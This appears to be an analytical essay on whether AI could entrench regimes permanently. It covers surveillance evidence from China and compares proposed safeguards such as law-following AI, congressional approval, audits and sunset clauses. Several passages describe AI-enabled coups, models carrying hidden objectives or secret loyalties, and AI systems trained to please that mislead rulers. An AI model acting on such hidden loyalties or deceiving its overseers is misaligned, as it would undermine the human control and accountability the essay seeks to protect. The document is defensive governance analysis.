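Suppose internal causes account for four percentage points of the 5% and foreign enemies for one. If AI removed every internal cause, the yearly chance would fall to 1%, and half of such regimes would still be gone within 69 years. For half to last 693 years, they would also have to remove nine-tenths of the foreign threat. For half to last a million years, the yearly chance from all causes would have to be about one in 1.4 million.

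In practice, the chance of reversal changes over time. A new regime may be fragile until it has dealt with its opponents, and an old dictator's illness can start a fight over the succession. Some shocks also hit many regimes at once, as in Eastern Europe in 1989.

Regimes also differ in how likely they are to fall, so an average rate is misleading. If half of them have a 5% chance of falling each year and the other half 0.1%, the average at the start is 2.55%. Applying that rate throughout would predict that 27% survive 50 years. The actual share would be 51%, because the fragile regimes fall early and most of those left are very hard to remove.

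To estimate a real rate of reversal, researchers would need a list of regimes that use AI in place of soldiers and officials, including how many years each was at risk and how each ended. To be 95% confident that the yearly chance of reversal was below 0.1%, they would have to observe about 3,000 regime-years without a single reversal. Nobody will have such data in time to act on it, because that could mean observing 50 regimes for 60 years. The calculation also assumes that the regimes' fates are independent.

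It is more practical to measure how much a particular AI tool weakens a particular cause of collapse, but even here there is little evidence. *Here Are The Pathways*, a forum post on routes to lock-in, calls AI-enabled coups a convincing threat model with "little empirical work" behind it. The evidence on surveillance is better.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether facial recognition helps Chinese authorities prevent unrest. From news reports, they collected 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition companies, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other public security bodies. They compared prefectures, the level of government below the province, quarter by quarter.

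Unrest led to purchases of facial recognition. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. To test whether unrest was the cause, the researchers looked only at unrest they could predict from local weather on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. The effect was larger with this method, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. That estimate is less certain than it looks, because the method divides the data at random, and the median across 100 random divisions was 0.24.

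It was harder to establish whether the purchases reduced unrest, because police buy more of the technology where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make it look as if facial recognition caused unrest. The researchers tested whether weather that usually brings people out to protest had less effect where police had already bought more AI. An extra standard deviation of past purchases cut the weather's effect by about a quarter. This baseline estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, though two versions that adjust for population reach 5%. The weather's effect fell by more than half where police had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone made no clear difference.

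Unlike the weather, the stock of AI is under people's control, so a prefecture that buys a lot of facial recognition might also be making more arrests, which would produce the same pattern. Beraja and colleagues tested some alternative explanations. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no reliable effect on unrest. Adjusting for police hiring barely changed the result, and neither past unrest nor local leaders' promotion prospects explained it. These tests make their interpretation more likely but don't rule out every other explanation.

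Police hiring bears directly on the argument about replacing people. A year after buying the technology, police departments still needed officers, but they hired fewer, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

The purchases also helped the industry. Within two years of a first contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a company was producing nearly 49% more software, including products for commercial customers, and was about three times as likely to begin exporting. The researchers describe a possible cycle in which AI strengthens the regime, whose spending then improves the AI.

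In a later paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI, and especially likely to buy it from China after domestic unrest. These imports coincide with wider declines in the quality of the importing countries' institutions. That fits the earlier findings, but it doesn't show that the technology caused the decline, because a government that has decided to crack down may both buy cameras and weaken its courts.

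None of this measures how long a regime will last. If facial recognition cut the chance of a successful uprising by a quarter, and uprisings accounted for 11% of unconstitutional exits, as in Svolik's count, the technology would prevent fewer than 3% of those exits. This rough figure could be too low, because protests sometimes set off coups, or too high, because most local protests don't threaten the government. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China's stability comes mainly from AI.

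In November 2022, after the period the study covered, people in several Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns despite the cameras. Police used phone data and facial recognition to trace some of them, but within weeks the government dropped most of the restrictions. The surveillance made protesting riskier, but it didn't prevent the protests or spare the government from having to respond.

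### Decisions made in a hurry

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They think choices made in those years could be very hard to reverse, partly because people and institutions would not speed up as much as technology. If technology advanced ten times as fast as usual, a president's four-year term would contain 40 years' worth of technological change, and voters would get no extra elections in which to react to it.

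They list several ways for those in power to make their choices last. Governments might sign treaties that AI systems enforce indefinitely, even if both sides later regret them. People might alter their own preferences, or their children's, so that nobody later wants to change course. A world government could also emerge, either because one country comes to dominate the rest or because the major powers agree to manage the upheaval together. It would have no foreign rival to bring it down.

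A fairly small lead could lead to domination. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example in which each economy's size at time t is e to the power t², so that growth keeps accelerating. A leader one time unit ahead is then e²ᵗ⁺¹ times as large as its rival, which is about 20 times at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2. With ordinary exponential growth, eᵗ, the leader would stay about 2.7 times as large forever. Nobody knows whether an AI economy would accelerate like this, or for how long. A rival that could steal or copy the leader's technology also wouldn't necessarily stay one time unit behind.

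MacAskill is cautious about all this in his later work. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds the first immortal beings and the settlement of space to the list of mechanisms, but he writes there that he isn't very confident any of it will happen. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. This means, roughly, that events before 2100 will settle a third of what is now uncertain about how well things go, mostly through causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. That would be an extraordinary amount for one century, but most of the uncertainty would remain.

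### Would it last decades or centuries?

The objection that AI is too unreliable to keep a regime in power applies mainly to the next few decades. A ruler who gave an army to systems as unreliable as those of 2026 might be overthrown within a year. Identical copies also share their flaws. In July 2024 one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a successful cyberattack can give the attacker control of the weapons, so a foreign power that found a flaw in a robot army could take it over as well as disable it. A regime could protect itself by using several different systems, but then it would have to worry about them disagreeing, much as dictators now worry about their generals.

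Engineers may fix these faults, which would weaken the objection. While the faults remain, the objection still offers limited comfort, because if a dictator loses control to AI systems, nobody else regains power.

Rivalry between states matters more over centuries than over decades. Foreign armies are unlikely to conquer a country with nuclear weapons, so people living under an entrenched regime there can't expect them to come to the rescue within a few decades. Over several hundred years, though, rivals get many chances to overtake the regime, infiltrate it or offer its people somewhere better to go. This objection to permanence fails if one power outgrows all the others, or if the main powers agree to protect one another's regimes.

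Central control can also be brittle because rulers hear what their subordinates want them to hear. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported harvests that didn't exist, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. AI systems trained to please a ruler could mislead him similarly. A regime with a fixed doctrine may also fall behind, as Soviet biology did when the state suppressed genetics for decades. Finnveden and his co-authors would answer that a competent AGI could change its methods while keeping its goal. That's plausible if the goal is simply to keep one group in power, but less so if it is a detailed ideology that no longer fits the world.

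But brittle regimes can last a long time, even without AI. China's Communist Party survived the Great Leap Forward, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, through a famine that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. So brittleness is a reason to doubt that a regime will last for centuries, but little reason to expect it to fall within a lifetime.

Predictions that a regime will be permanent have a poor record. The Nazis said their Reich would last a thousand years, and it lasted 12. In 1979 Jeane Kirkpatrick, later US ambassador to the United Nations, argued that no Communist society had ever become democratic and that history gave no grounds for expecting one to. By the end of 1990 Hungary, Czechoslovakia and East Germany had all held free elections. In January 1989 East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, said the Berlin Wall would still stand in 50 or even 100 years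 if the reasons for it remained, but it opened that November.

This record of failed predictions should make anyone suspicious of confident claims about centuries. It is much weaker evidence against claims about decades, since someone who predicted every year from 1950 that East Germany would survive another ten years would have been right far more often than wrong. The failed predictions also concerned regimes that depended on human soldiers and officials, who could refuse to act. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, security forces faced about 70,000 demonstrators and didn't open fire. *AGI and Lock-in* is about what happens when machines replace those soldiers and officials, which we can't determine from history.

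The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth would meet competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so "forever" isn't really at issue. That is too far off to help anyone who wants a closed court reopened. His more relevant objection is that MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and limit competition between values, so that no culture entrenches itself by out-competing the rest. If people built such a power to keep the future open, a later ruler could use it to prevent further change.

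## Which safeguards would keep reversal possible?

If machines replace the soldiers and officials who could refuse an order, one safeguard would be to build the machines to refuse unlawful orders. Other proposals would require a government to get permission before deploying such machines, divide control of them among rival institutions, or give every permission an end date. These safeguards can be compared by what abuse each would stop, who could switch it off, whether anyone would notice if it failed, and what drawbacks it would have.

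### Law-following AI

Law-following AI refuses unlawful actions even when the person or body it works for orders them. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that the law should require this of AI agents in high-stakes work, above all in government. They define agents as systems that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, which the systems of 2025 could not. An agent would have to refuse illegal orders and avoid illegal ways of carrying out lawful ones. If an official asked it to find out who had leaked a document, it could search the office's own records but not break into a reporter's phone.

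Older proposals had programmers translate a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and his co-authors rely instead on models' ability to read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language. They would impose legal duties on AI agents themselves without making them legal persons. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) calls this their central innovation.

O'Keefe and colleagues use a prison to explain why after-the-fact penalties aren't enough. A warden who wants to make an example of a disrespectful prisoner forges a doctor's note that stops the prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner permanently loses some of his sight. Today he can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, he couldn't sue the system, because the statute allows suits only against a "person".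 He couldn't sue the medical staff, because the system deceived them, and in some states he couldn't sue the state either, because its immunity is too strong. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want agencies to test a system before deployment and keep it out of sensitive roles unless it reaches a minimum score. As a backstop, courts could cancel orders issued by systems that weren't built to follow the law.

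Someone still has to decide what the law is. An AI agent that relied on its own reading might reach a radical conclusion and apply it to thousands of people the same day. O'Keefe and his co-authors find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide, while ignoring improper reasons for a ruling, such as a bribe to the judge. But many legal questions inside the executive branch never reach a court. The president can also issue interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The most serious gap in the proposal is that the article leaves open whether Congress may require AI systems to disobey those interpretations. If Congress may not, a president could disable the safeguard with a memo, because the AI would follow the law as the president's lawyers described it.

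Giving judges the last word is also risky, because one trial judge with unusual views could change how every government agent behaves. The article suggests that randomly chosen panels of three judges from around the country should hear such disputes first.

Outsiders might not notice a failure, because a system could behave well in tests and break the law later, and a legal opinion that narrowed its duties might stay secret. The idea could cause problems even if it worked. More than 40 scholars discussed it at Cambridge in August 2025, and O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) record their criticisms in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support. Designers would have to choose whether systems read statutes by their wording or their purpose, and that choice would apply everywhere at once. Some participants also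 feared that legal duties for AI would deflect attention from its developers. The 2025 article names slower adoption by government as perhaps the most significant objection, and offers mostly optimism that better design can solve the problem.

As of late 2026, developers voluntarily instruct their models to obey the law. Congress has not made such instructions a condition of government work.

### Asking Congress first

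A law-following system can still exploit loopholes, because exploiting a loophole is legal. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, concedes this and proposes that Congress approve the riskiest government systems one at a time. He compares this to the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. If one AI system did most of a department's work, its design would matter at least as much as the choice of the department's head. The scheme has six steps:

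1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", where abuse would threaten the constitutional order and would be hard to remedy afterwards. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments.
2. Congress bans AI from those uses by default, much as the Posse Comitatus Act keeps regular troops out of domestic policing.
3. Congress exempts narrow AI tools, and also testing and development, so that agencies can build a prototype to show it.
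4. The president submits a detailed proposal that covers the models, safeguards, test results, permitted users and purposes, and the changes the agency may make later without asking.
5. After negotiation, Congress approves that one system by ordinary law. It can require reports, set an end date, or provide that any breach of the safeguards cancels the approval.
6. Officials who wilfully deploy a system without approval face civil and criminal penalties, and so do suppliers who wilfully help them.

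Few members of Congress could judge such a proposal without help, so O'Keefe proposes an expert office, provisionally called the Congressional AI Research Office. It would have some shared nonpartisan experts, plus separate majority and minority staff so that each party had advisers it trusted. Members could try out prototypes there, including classified ones. Congress once had an Office of Technology Assessment but stopped funding it in 1995. O'Keefe doesn't want the new office to depend on the Commerce Department's testing centre, because that centre answers to the president who is asking for approval.

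The obvious objection is that Congress often struggles to pass a budget on time, and the government might fall behind criminals and foreign rivals while Congress argued about AI. O'Keefe calls this concern reasonable but thinks automating the executive without stronger oversight would be disastrous. He also points out that early Congresses set the army's troop numbers and even its daily rations.

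If Congress did nothing, the president would get no new power, so deadlock would at least favour caution, which it does not do under the National Emergencies Act. As few as 41 senators could usually block a system.

That advantage disappears once Congress approves a system. If the approval has no end date, a president who likes the system can veto a law to end it, and 34 senators are enough to sustain the veto and keep the system running. Every approval ought therefore to have a sunset clause, though O'Keefe treats these clauses as an option for particularly risky cases.

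The scheme is still a proposal, and enforcing it would also depend heavily on the president, since the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute officials who broke the ban. O'Keefe models the penalties on the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress hasn't granted. No official is known to have been prosecuted under that act. Suppliers may be easier to deter because they have to think about the next administration too. But if officials deployed a system secretly, Congress might not find out for years.

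### Dividing control

Tom Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought propose several ways to stop one person from controlling the strongest AI. One is to publish rules of use in government contracts and in the documents that describe how a model should behave. The rules would require AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. They would also forbid government systems from serving a political party's interests and prevent any one person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup. More tentatively, Davidson and his co-authors suggest that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens.

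Davidson and his co-authors considered contracts especially promising because a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms on its own. The Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic weakens that argument. Rules in a statute would be harder to remove than contract terms. Some developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, so outsiders can compare them with what public models do, but outsiders can't do this for military systems whose contracts are secret.

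Independent auditors could look for secret loyalties, but they would need to do far more than query the model. Forethought cites an experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Teams with access to its training data found it, while a team that could only query the model didn't. Forethought therefore recommends giving auditors access to the model's internals, its training data and ideally the code and its full editing history. Developers should also store a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places, so that later tampering can be detected. These measures slow researchers down and create records that a court might later demand. A company's leaders could undermine the audit by narrowing the auditor's access, and when an audit finds nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the model has no secret loyalty or the auditor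 missed it. The audits that companies have promised under the White House accord, and those that Illinois will require from 2028, are aimed at safety more generally.

Sharing access would keep a few people from being the only ones with AI that can plan a campaign, find software flaws or detect a hidden loyalty. The report proposes sharing different abilities with different people. Defenders of critical computer systems would get hacking tools before anyone else, auditors and many employees would get the AI that does AI research, and the public would usually get strategic advice. Weapons research would stay restricted, and several government bodies would oversee it. No law yet gives Congress and the courts a shared right of access.

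Buying from several suppliers would limit the damage if one developer's systems were secretly loyal to its chief executive. The suppliers would have to be independent at every stage of development, because three contractors that build their software with the same model could all pass on the same hidden loyalty. Using several suppliers costs more and makes it harder to get systems to work together. It also does little to restrain a government that can turn to the most willing supplier, even when it has agreements with several, as the Pentagon did in 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

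Davidson and his co-authors admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these measures. But they argue that people who would lose access or influence might resist, and that many leaders would only seize power if they had an easy opportunity. This argument is persuasive for opportunists, but a leader who had already decided to stay in power would probably start by removing the measures that nobody outside could see.

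### Witnesses, tools and end dates

Most of these safeguards rely on insiders to report failures. The whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 centres on catastrophic risks, so it might not cover a warning about an unlawful surveillance contract. A Senate bill from May 2025 would protect AI company employees nationwide who report security flaws or violations of federal law. Federal employees already have such protection, but it depends on offices that a president can weaken without changing the law. In 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the office that investigates retaliation, and the board that hears employees' appeals lacked a quorum for about half a year, which stalled those appeals.

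Protecting whistleblowers helps less if software has replaced most of the people who might speak up. Forethought suggests that AI systems should alert independent bodies when someone asks for help with a coup. In their research agenda on the executive branch, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could report abuses to Congress, answer subpoenas automatically or obey a court order as soon as a judge issues it, but they don't offer a design for any of this. A foreign spy who could trick such a system into raising a false alarm might get it to disclose real secrets, and officials would then have a good excuse to turn the reporting off.

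Courts and Congress could also use their own AI to find patterns across thousands of cases, draft laws faster or audit an executive-branch system without exposing classified details. A president can't switch off tools that another branch runs, but the company that supplies them might be able to, and Congress may be trying to oversee that same company. The House began offering its staff Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, but it is an office assistant, and staff can't use it to inspect a system inside the FBI.

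A sunset clause ends a power automatically unless legislators renew it, so it works without a whistleblower or auditor. Its weakness is that renewal can become routine. Congress put an end date on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad and also picks up Americans' messages to them. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The deadlines forced debates, and the 2024 renewal placed new limits on FBI searches. But legislators can only make good use of a deadline if they know what the programme has been doing.

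*The Digital Gorilla* combines many of these ideas in a separation-of-powers scheme. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and companies, and want each to check the others. Some checks would be local or dispersed. Communities could veto an AI deployment after seeing an assessment of its effects, people could override AI decisions in high-stakes work, and an AI system's authority to decide would expire unless someone renewed it. Central checks would include a ban on AI decisions in criminal sentencing and asylum cases, and an oversight body with subpoena power.

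The ban would be the easiest of these to monitor, since a defendant knows whether a judge passed sentence, though not whether the judge copied a machine's answer. The oversight body has a bigger problem, because after *Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss its members if Congress put it in the executive branch. Parra-Orlandoni and her co-authors warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall. They also leave open who would be accountable when an AI decision causes harm. Existing law contains parts of the scheme, such as sunset clauses and competition law, but these don't form the system of checks that the article describes.

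### An AI system for criminal investigations

O'Keefe's main example is an AI system that combines data the government already holds or can lawfully get, such as purchased records, camera footage, intelligence and mortgage applications. The system identifies possible crimes, obtains warrants for more information and decides whether to recommend prosecution. It could catch thousands of criminals the police would otherwise miss, but it could also search for offences by the president's opponents while ignoring the same offences by allies.

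Suppose each of two parties has 100,000 donors, and the system can find a chargeable offence by 2% of them. If officials search only the opposition's donors, they get 2,000 solid cases against opponents and none against supporters. Every suspect may be guilty and every warrant valid, so a law-following system that saw one case at a time would have no reason to refuse. Targeting people for their politics is unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Armstrong* (1996) that defendants need credible evidence of unequal treatment before they can get the government's files on it. The most useful record would therefore be a list of everyone officials had searched for, including those they never charged, with a copy kept outside the executive branch.

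If the FBI wanted this system, each safeguard would require something different:

| Safeguard | Before deployment | During use | Afterwards | Under a hostile successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law-following design | The FBI tests whether it refuses unlawful searches | It refuses them and logs the order | Courts cancel unlawful actions | Weak: new legal opinions can redefine its duties |
| Congressional approval | Congress approves the system, its users and its purposes | Committees receive reports | Congress amends or ends the approval | The ban on other systems survives, but so does this approval until it expires |
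| Rules of use | The contract bans partisan targeting | Officials record a reason for every search | Outsiders compare published reports with the rules | Weak: officials can negotiate new terms |
| Audits | Auditors inspect the code and training data | They check every update and sample the searches | They report to Congress | Survives only if a statute guarantees access |
| Shared access | Experts from both parties test it | A court receives a copy of the search log | Investigators can use that copy | Old records survive; new ones may stop |
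| Several suppliers | A second developer prepares a replacement | Its model reviews some of the first system's cases | The FBI can switch | Weak if both suppliers obey |
| Protected whistleblowing | Staff get a channel outside the FBI | People approve the important steps | Witnesses testify | The law survives; enforcement may not |
| AI for courts and Congress | Their staff learn to test the system | Their tools look for bias across cases | The tools help review old convictions | Survives if their supplier stands firm |
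| Sunset clause | The approval sets an end date | Congress studies the system's record | The system stops unless Congress renews it | Strong, unless officials defy the law |
| Barred decisions | A statute reserves warrants and charges for people | Judges and prosecutors decide | Courts cancel decisions that machines made | Survives, though people may rubber-stamp |

Few of these requirements exist today. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test "high-impact" AI, which includes many law enforcement uses, before relying on it. But agencies can grant themselves waivers, and a president can withdraw the instruction.

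Suppose Congress approves the system for two years in June 2028 and a hostile president takes office in January 2029. In the first week the president could replace the FBI's director, dismiss the Justice Department's inspector general and order a new legal opinion on which searches are allowed. The approval would still have about 17 months to run, long enough to investigate many of the opposition's candidates for the 2030 midterms. Congress could shorten that period by making every approval lapse 90 days after a new president takes office. The new president would then have to ask Congress for a new approval, which would usually need 60 votes in the Senate even if the president's party held both chambers. A well-meaning president would face the same obstacle, and some investigations would stop while Congress decided.

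A president could also ignore the deadline. The supplier would then have to choose between obeying the president and obeying a criminal statute that a later administration might enforce. Even if the supplier cut off support, a model already installed on government computers might keep working. The copy of the search log wouldn't stop the system either, but it would let a later government find the people wrongly singled out and reopen their cases.

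### How hard should a safeguard be to change?

The best argument for strong entrenchment is that the people most likely to abuse a power shouldn't be able to repeal its limits. Nobody knows who will control the strongest AI in ten years, so rivals today have a reason to agree on rules that would protect whichever of them loses. Forethought makes a similar argument, which holds only until one side has the power. Formal rules will also matter more if AI removes informal restraints, such as officials who stall or resign. Repealing a constitutional amendment that protects elections and courts from automated forces would take two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

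The best argument for making rules easy to revise is that nobody yet knows which rules are right. O'Keefe and colleagues say their own definition of an AI agent is probably too demanding for legislation, and that a broad definition would wrongly cover many existing systems. If Congress and the states entrenched either definition in the Constitution, correcting it could take years. The constitutional ban on alcohol was in force for nearly 14 years before it was repealed.

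Strict obedience can also preserve injustice. In the 1850s, federal law required people to return those who had escaped slavery, and some Northern juries refused to convict people who had helped them. Law-following AI would have returned the fugitives. O'Keefe and his co-authors accept that some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to develop, but they haven't worked out how much disobedience an AI should be capable of.

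A safeguard's definitions, tests and lists of approved systems quickly go out of date, so an ordinary majority should be able to change them. There is a much better case for entrenching the rules that approvals expire, that records go to someone outside the executive, and that elections happen on time. An expiry rule also restores some of the power Congress lost when *INS v. Chadha* struck down the legislative veto, because either chamber can end a system's approval by declining to renew it, which leaves the president nothing to veto.

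A stubborn minority might still let a valuable system lapse. For most investigative systems, that seems a better mistake than letting one run too long, because a later vote can restart a lapsed system, while one that runs too long might help jail the people who would have voted to end it. Defences against missiles or cyberattacks need longer approvals and a temporary fallback, because even a short gap could be disastrous.

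Giving more institutions a copy of a dangerous model raises the risk of theft. If each holder independently has a 2% chance of losing its copy to thieves in a given year, the chance that at least one copy is stolen rises from 2% with one holder to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, with ten. For models that could help build weapons, most overseers should therefore be able to inspect the system and its logs where they are, without taking a copy. But they would then depend on the developer or agency to let them in, and a hostile leader could shut them out. For less dangerous abilities, such as political strategy, Forethought would give trusted outsiders the same access as the head of state.
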